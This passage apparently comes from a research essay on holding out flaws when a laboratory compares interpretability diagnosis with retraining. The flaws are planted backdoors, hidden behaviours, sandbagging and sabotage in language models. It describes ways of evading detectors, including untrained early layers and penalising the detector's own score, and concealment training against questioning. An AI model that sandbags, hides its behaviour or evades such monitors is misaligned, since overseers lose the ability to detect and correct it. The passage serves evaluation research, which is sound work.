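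A developer often has an earlier version of its model, so an experiment can realistically give both sides one as a reference. A twin is unrealistic, because training one requires knowing which examples to correct. Even an earlier version reveals more about the flaw in an experiment than in practice, because the laboratory's training does little besides plant the flaw. A laboratory that wants to supply a reference could mix the planting examples into a much larger run of ordinary training and provide the model from before that run.

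Khilar's method detects a mark left by the planting, which may not be what causes the flaw. When Khilar restored every weight that the method reads to its original value, the backdoor still worked on 97% of triggered prompts. In another model, later training on clean data had destroyed the backdoor, yet the method still ranked its trigger first. If an experiment scored only diagnoses, naming that trigger would count as fully correct even though the backdoor no longer existed.

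### Inputs, flaws, families and planting methods

Experimenters can hold out four different things, and each closes off a different shortcut.

| Held out until the test | Example | Shortcut it blocks | Shortcut it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | New questions about locks | Learning the answers to the test questions | Knowing that the flaw concerns locks |
| Flaws | A copy that refuses questions about gardening, after practice on locks | Reusing a known diagnosis or repair | Expecting another refusal |
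| Flaw families | No practice on refusals at all | Building tools or training data for that kind of behaviour | Recognising how the laboratory plants things |
| Planting methods | Practice on flaws planted with conversations, test on flaws planted with documents | Reading the traces of one kind of training | Detecting that some fine-tuning took place |

People who plant flaws can also use held-out flaws to check their own work. In Anthropic's hidden-objective game, Marks and colleagues trained their model to exploit 47 of the 52 reward-model errors and held out the other 5, which let them confirm that it had learned the general aim.

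Khilar's results show how much these kinds of holding out can differ. After developing the method on 23 triggers, Khilar fixed its rules in writing and tested it on new triggers. On ordinary backdoors in two kinds of language model, its top candidate was part of the trigger in all 14 cases. But only the triggers and one of the two model types were new, while the misbehaviour and the general recipe for planting it stayed the same.

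The method had a perfect score on unseen flaws, but it recovered no triggers when Khilar planted flaws in ways it had not seen. In one variant, an attacker left the first 13 layers untrained, filled them with plausible-looking changes, and placed the backdoor in the layers above. The method recovered the trigger from none of 16 such models. In another, the attacker added the method's own score to the training objective as a penalty. The method then failed on both triggers tested, whatever the strength of the penalty, and the backdoor worked as well as before.

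A side can also prepare for triggers of the wrong form. Khilar's method reports only tokens made of at least three letters, so it could never name a trigger that consists of whitespace. One model in the sandbagging game had such a trigger. It underperformed when the list of available tools used four-space indentation and performed normally when the list used two-space indentation.

### What AuditBench held out

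In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of 14 behaviours by two methods, training some models on conversations that demonstrate it and others on 40,000 invented documents that describe it. Many of the models then admitted to the behaviour when asked. According to the researchers' announcement, models trained on conversations confessed on about 9% of prompts and those trained on documents on about 51%. The researchers therefore trained the models to conceal the behaviour, either by fine-tuning them on rewritten answers without the confession or by using KTO, a stronger method that also penalised the original confessions. With two planting methods and two concealment methods for each behaviour, AuditBench has 56 models.

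The researchers set aside 12 models for developing their tools. These models covered six behaviours and both planting methods, but only the milder concealment training. The researchers used them to choose settings such as how strongly to push activations in a given direction and how strictly to filter the sparse autoencoder's output.

With ordinary conversation alone, the agent identified the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs. This rose to 58.0% with the best additional tool, which had the model continue raw text from prompts written by a second model. The tool did best on models whose behaviour had been planted with documents, reaching 87% with the milder concealment training and 83% with KTO, probably because those models had learned about the behaviour from raw text. So this tool, too, benefited from the way the researchers had planted the flaws.

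The five internal tools helped on average in only one of the four groups. The table gives the change in success rate, in percentage points, compared with conversation alone.

| Concealment training | Planted with documents | Planted with conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on rewritten answers | +6.7 | Almost no change |
| KTO | −3.5 | −3.8 |

These averages seem to include the development behaviours. The paper mentions no exclusion, and it reports 64 runs for each of two development behaviours, which is 16 runs on each of the four models with that behaviour.

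This probably matters little for the best tool. Its lead over conversation alone is 22.5 points across 56 models. The 12 development models cannot account for all of that, because the tool would have had to raise success on them by 22.5 × 56/12 = 105 points. The 24 models that share a behaviour with the development set could in principle, with an average gain of 52.5 points.

The internal tools' gain of 6.7 points comes from a group of 14 models, six of which were development models. If those six had improved by about 16 points and the other eight not at all, the average would be the same. The researchers' main example of a sparse autoencoder helping also involves a development behaviour, opposition to AI regulation. The agent identified it in 8 of 16 runs with the autoencoder and 1 of 16 without it. But the internal tools didn't help in the group whose behaviours were planted with conversations,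 which also included six development models. Sheshadri and colleagues chart the results for every model, so it should be possible to recalculate the averages without the development behaviours.

Knowing the flaw can also make a tool look better than it is. While developing the tools, the researchers told a language model what the hidden behaviour was and had it judge whether each output pointed towards that behaviour. This is much easier than working out the behaviour from scratch. In one case, a model hard-coded the answers to programming tests, and the autoencoder found entries about the input and output formats of programming problems. Someone who knew the flaw would see the connection at once, but the agent, which didn't, asked general questions about puzzles and code. The laboratory should therefore judge diagnostic tools by what a team can do with them when the team doesn't know the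 flaw.

### When an adapter reports the wrong flaw

A diagnostic tool trained on planted flaws may learn to recognise only flaws of that kind. Introspection Adapters trains one such tool, a single LoRA adapter, on many models with known planted behaviours, so that a new model describes its own hidden behaviour in words when the adapter is added.

Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested this adapter on seven versions of a 14-billion-weight model, each with a different hidden behaviour. The share of answers that described the right behaviour ranged from 1.00 for some models to 0.00 for others. Where the adapter failed completely, the model described a wrong behaviour more than 95% of the time. In the laboratory's experiment, a diagnosis side that trusted such a report would probably waste its repair budget on a flaw that didn't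 exist.

Three of the seven behaviours came from the same collection as those used to train the adapter, so the test only partly covered new flaw families. The failures also depended on how the researchers had fine-tuned each model, so a familiar behaviour does not guarantee a correct report.

Kutsyk and Zieliński compared the adapter with their own method, which trains a new adapter for each model. Their method detected all seven behaviours and produced about half as many false reports. But it needs the data that planted the flaw, which is the highest of the seven information levels, whereas the older adapter needs only the model. An organisation auditing its own fine-tuned models would already have that data. In the laboratory's contest, the data would give the interpretability side the answer, which would be unfair unless the retraining side received the same data.

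### Blinding in the sandbagging game

Keeping flaws secret also takes organisation. In the sandbagging game, Taylor and colleagues kept the testers from learning which models were sandbagging, how they had been trained or what data had been used. The testers were not allowed to work out which original model each one came from. They also had to judge each model without comparing it with the others, because models made by the same team might resemble each other in ways that real ones wouldn't. Any tester who might have seen secret information had to disclose it.

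A referee enforced these rules, inspected the harmless models and judged the testers' reports. To win, the testers had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagging model was sandbagging and no more than 50% confident about any harmless one. They also had to explain their evidence clearly enough for the referee to follow.

The organisers first held a practice round with five other models to rehearse the handover and look for gaps in the information barrier. The planters made only a token effort to fool the testers in this round. The testers learned the results, which gave them practice on development flaws. The results also suggested that a model trained to imitate a genuinely weaker model is harder to catch than one trained on deliberate mistakes, so the planters used imitation in the main game.

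Three of the five models in the main game were decoys without the flaw. The planters gave two of them harmless oddities, such as overusing double negatives, and gave one of the sandbagging models the same oddity. A tester therefore couldn't identify a sandbagging model just by noticing that it had been fine-tuned. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic audit that also used decoys. A person working with an AI agent identified three models trained to sabotage the company and accused neither of two harmless ones. The sabotaging models had no training in concealment, so this was an easier test.

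The laboratory could add six healthy copies, each fine-tuned on harmless data, to its 24 flawed ones and count any damage that either side does to the healthy copies. It should vary how it trains them. Khilar's method at first raised false alarms on two of six clean models because they had been fine-tuned at a quarter of the usual learning rate. If all six had been trained in the same way as the models on which Khilar calibrated the method, this problem would not have appeared.

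After the sandbagging game, the researchers learned which models were which and tried further methods, including sparse autoencoders and adding noise to activations. Several looked promising. Taylor and colleagues warn that this is not strong evidence that the testers could have won with them, because a team with limited time can try only a few methods and settings. A researcher who knows the answer can also keep adjusting a method until it identifies the right model, and may stop looking once it does. The laboratory can publish such analyses as ideas for the next contest, but it should not count their successes toward either side's score.

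### Planters who train against only one side

The people who plant the flaws can bias the comparison even if no information about those flaws leaks. AuditBench's concealment training taught models to resist questioning, but not to hide their flaws from tools that read activations. The sandbagging game's design similarly let planters train models against methods that observe behaviour, but not against detectors that read internals. The planters could only add habits, such as the double negatives, that they hoped would confuse those detectors.

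This seems to favour internal tools. One researcher commenting on Sheshadri and colleagues' announcement of AuditBench thought it slightly unfair to the behavioural methods, but noted that the internal tools still did not win. The imbalance makes the behavioural methods' lead more convincing because it worked against them, though it would have been a serious objection if the internal tools had won. Another commenter replied that the result counts mainly against today's internal tools, because researchers have explored only a small part of what is possible.

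The imbalance may be realistic. Taylor and colleagues wanted to represent a developer who keeps internal detectors out of training so that the model never learns to evade them, whereas ordinary safety training works on a model's behaviour all the time. But a malicious developer could train against both, and Khilar's penalty shows that evading a known internal method may have no downside.

In a repair contest, the planters could also make a flaw resist further fine-tuning, which would put the retraining side at a disadvantage. The laboratory can measure both effects because each of its six flaw families has four copies. In every family, it could leave one copy unchanged, train one to resist fine-tuning, train one to hide its flaw from internal tools, and train the last to do both. Each side would then face six copies of each kind, and readers could see how much its result depends on what the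 planters trained against. The planters would need to know both sides' published methods equally well and should belong to neither side.

### How many flaws 24 copies are worth

The copies in a flaw family resemble one another, so they provide less evidence than 24 unrelated flaws would. A side that can repair one refusal can probably repair the next. If results within a family have a correlation of ρ, and each family has m copies, then n copies carry as much information about the average result as

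n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 24 copies in families of four and a correlation of 0.5, this is 24 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 9.6.

| Correlation within families | Effective number of flaws |
|---|---|
| 0 | 24 |
| 0.2 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 9.6 |
| 0.8 | 7.1 |
| 1 | 6 |

Khilar's results show such a correlation. Eight of the models used four trigger phrases, with two random starting points per phrase. When the attacker left the first six layers untrained, the method missed two of the eight, both with the trigger "Pelican dossier:". It missed the same two under two other attacks. Khilar therefore treats these rows of results as a single finding.

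The correction can change the conclusion of a contest. Suppose that, out of 24 copies, diagnosis repairs 18 and retraining repairs 12, including 9 that only diagnosis repairs and 3 that only retraining repairs. Diagnosis leads by 6 copies, or 25 percentage points. If the copies were independent, the standard error of this lead would be about 13.5 points. With an effective number of 9.6, it is about 21 points, so the lead is little more than one standard error and could easily be due to chance.

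Adding copies to the existing families would hardly help. Doubling every family to eight copies gives 48 / (1 + 7 × 0.5), or about 10.7 effective flaws, and six families can never give more than 12. Doubling the number of families instead, with four copies in each, gives 19.2. Even dividing the original 24 copies among 12 families of two would give 16. The laboratory should therefore spend any extra money on new families, although these take more work to design than new copies.

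### Hiding too much

The safest way to prevent shortcuts would be to tell the sides nothing and draw the flaws from every behaviour that anyone could plant, but then neither side could prepare. Both might repair only one or two of the 24 copies, which would give almost no evidence about which method is better.

A complete lack of practice would also hurt the diagnosis side more. Fine-tuning is mature and works in much the same way on many flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues found the raw output of internal tools too long and noisy for an agent to use, and they needed practice on known flaws to develop their filters. Without such practice, the diagnosis side would be using unfinished tools. But if it practiced on the same flaws used in the test, its tools might not work on any others.

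Real developers know roughly what training their model received and what has gone wrong with similar models. The laboratory could give both sides comparable knowledge by publishing a long menu of behaviours and planting methods, then secretly drawing the test flaws from it at random. If the menu had 200 behaviours, ten different random guesses would include the right one 5% of the time, compared with 71% for AuditBench's 14 behaviours. Both sides could still prepare for the kinds of flaw on the menu.

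The published menu could deliberately omit some families of flaws so that the test also includes unfamiliar ones. The laboratory should report those results separately, because developers who keep meeting the same few problems will care most about new flaws in familiar families, while those worried about failures nobody has seen before will care more about unfamiliar families.

Families that the sides practise on cannot be used for the test. If the laboratory used four of its six families for practice, the remaining eight copies would be worth only 8/2.5, or 3.2, independent flaws. With AI agents, the laboratory could instead run six rounds, each with fresh agents that practise on five families and are tested on the sixth, so that all 24 copies eventually serve as held-out flaws. Each side would have to retune its tools in every round. If tuning cost $5,000 each time, the total would be $30,000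 instead of $5,000, but the diagnosis side could use the same sparse autoencoders throughout, as long as it had trained them without any of the flawed copies.
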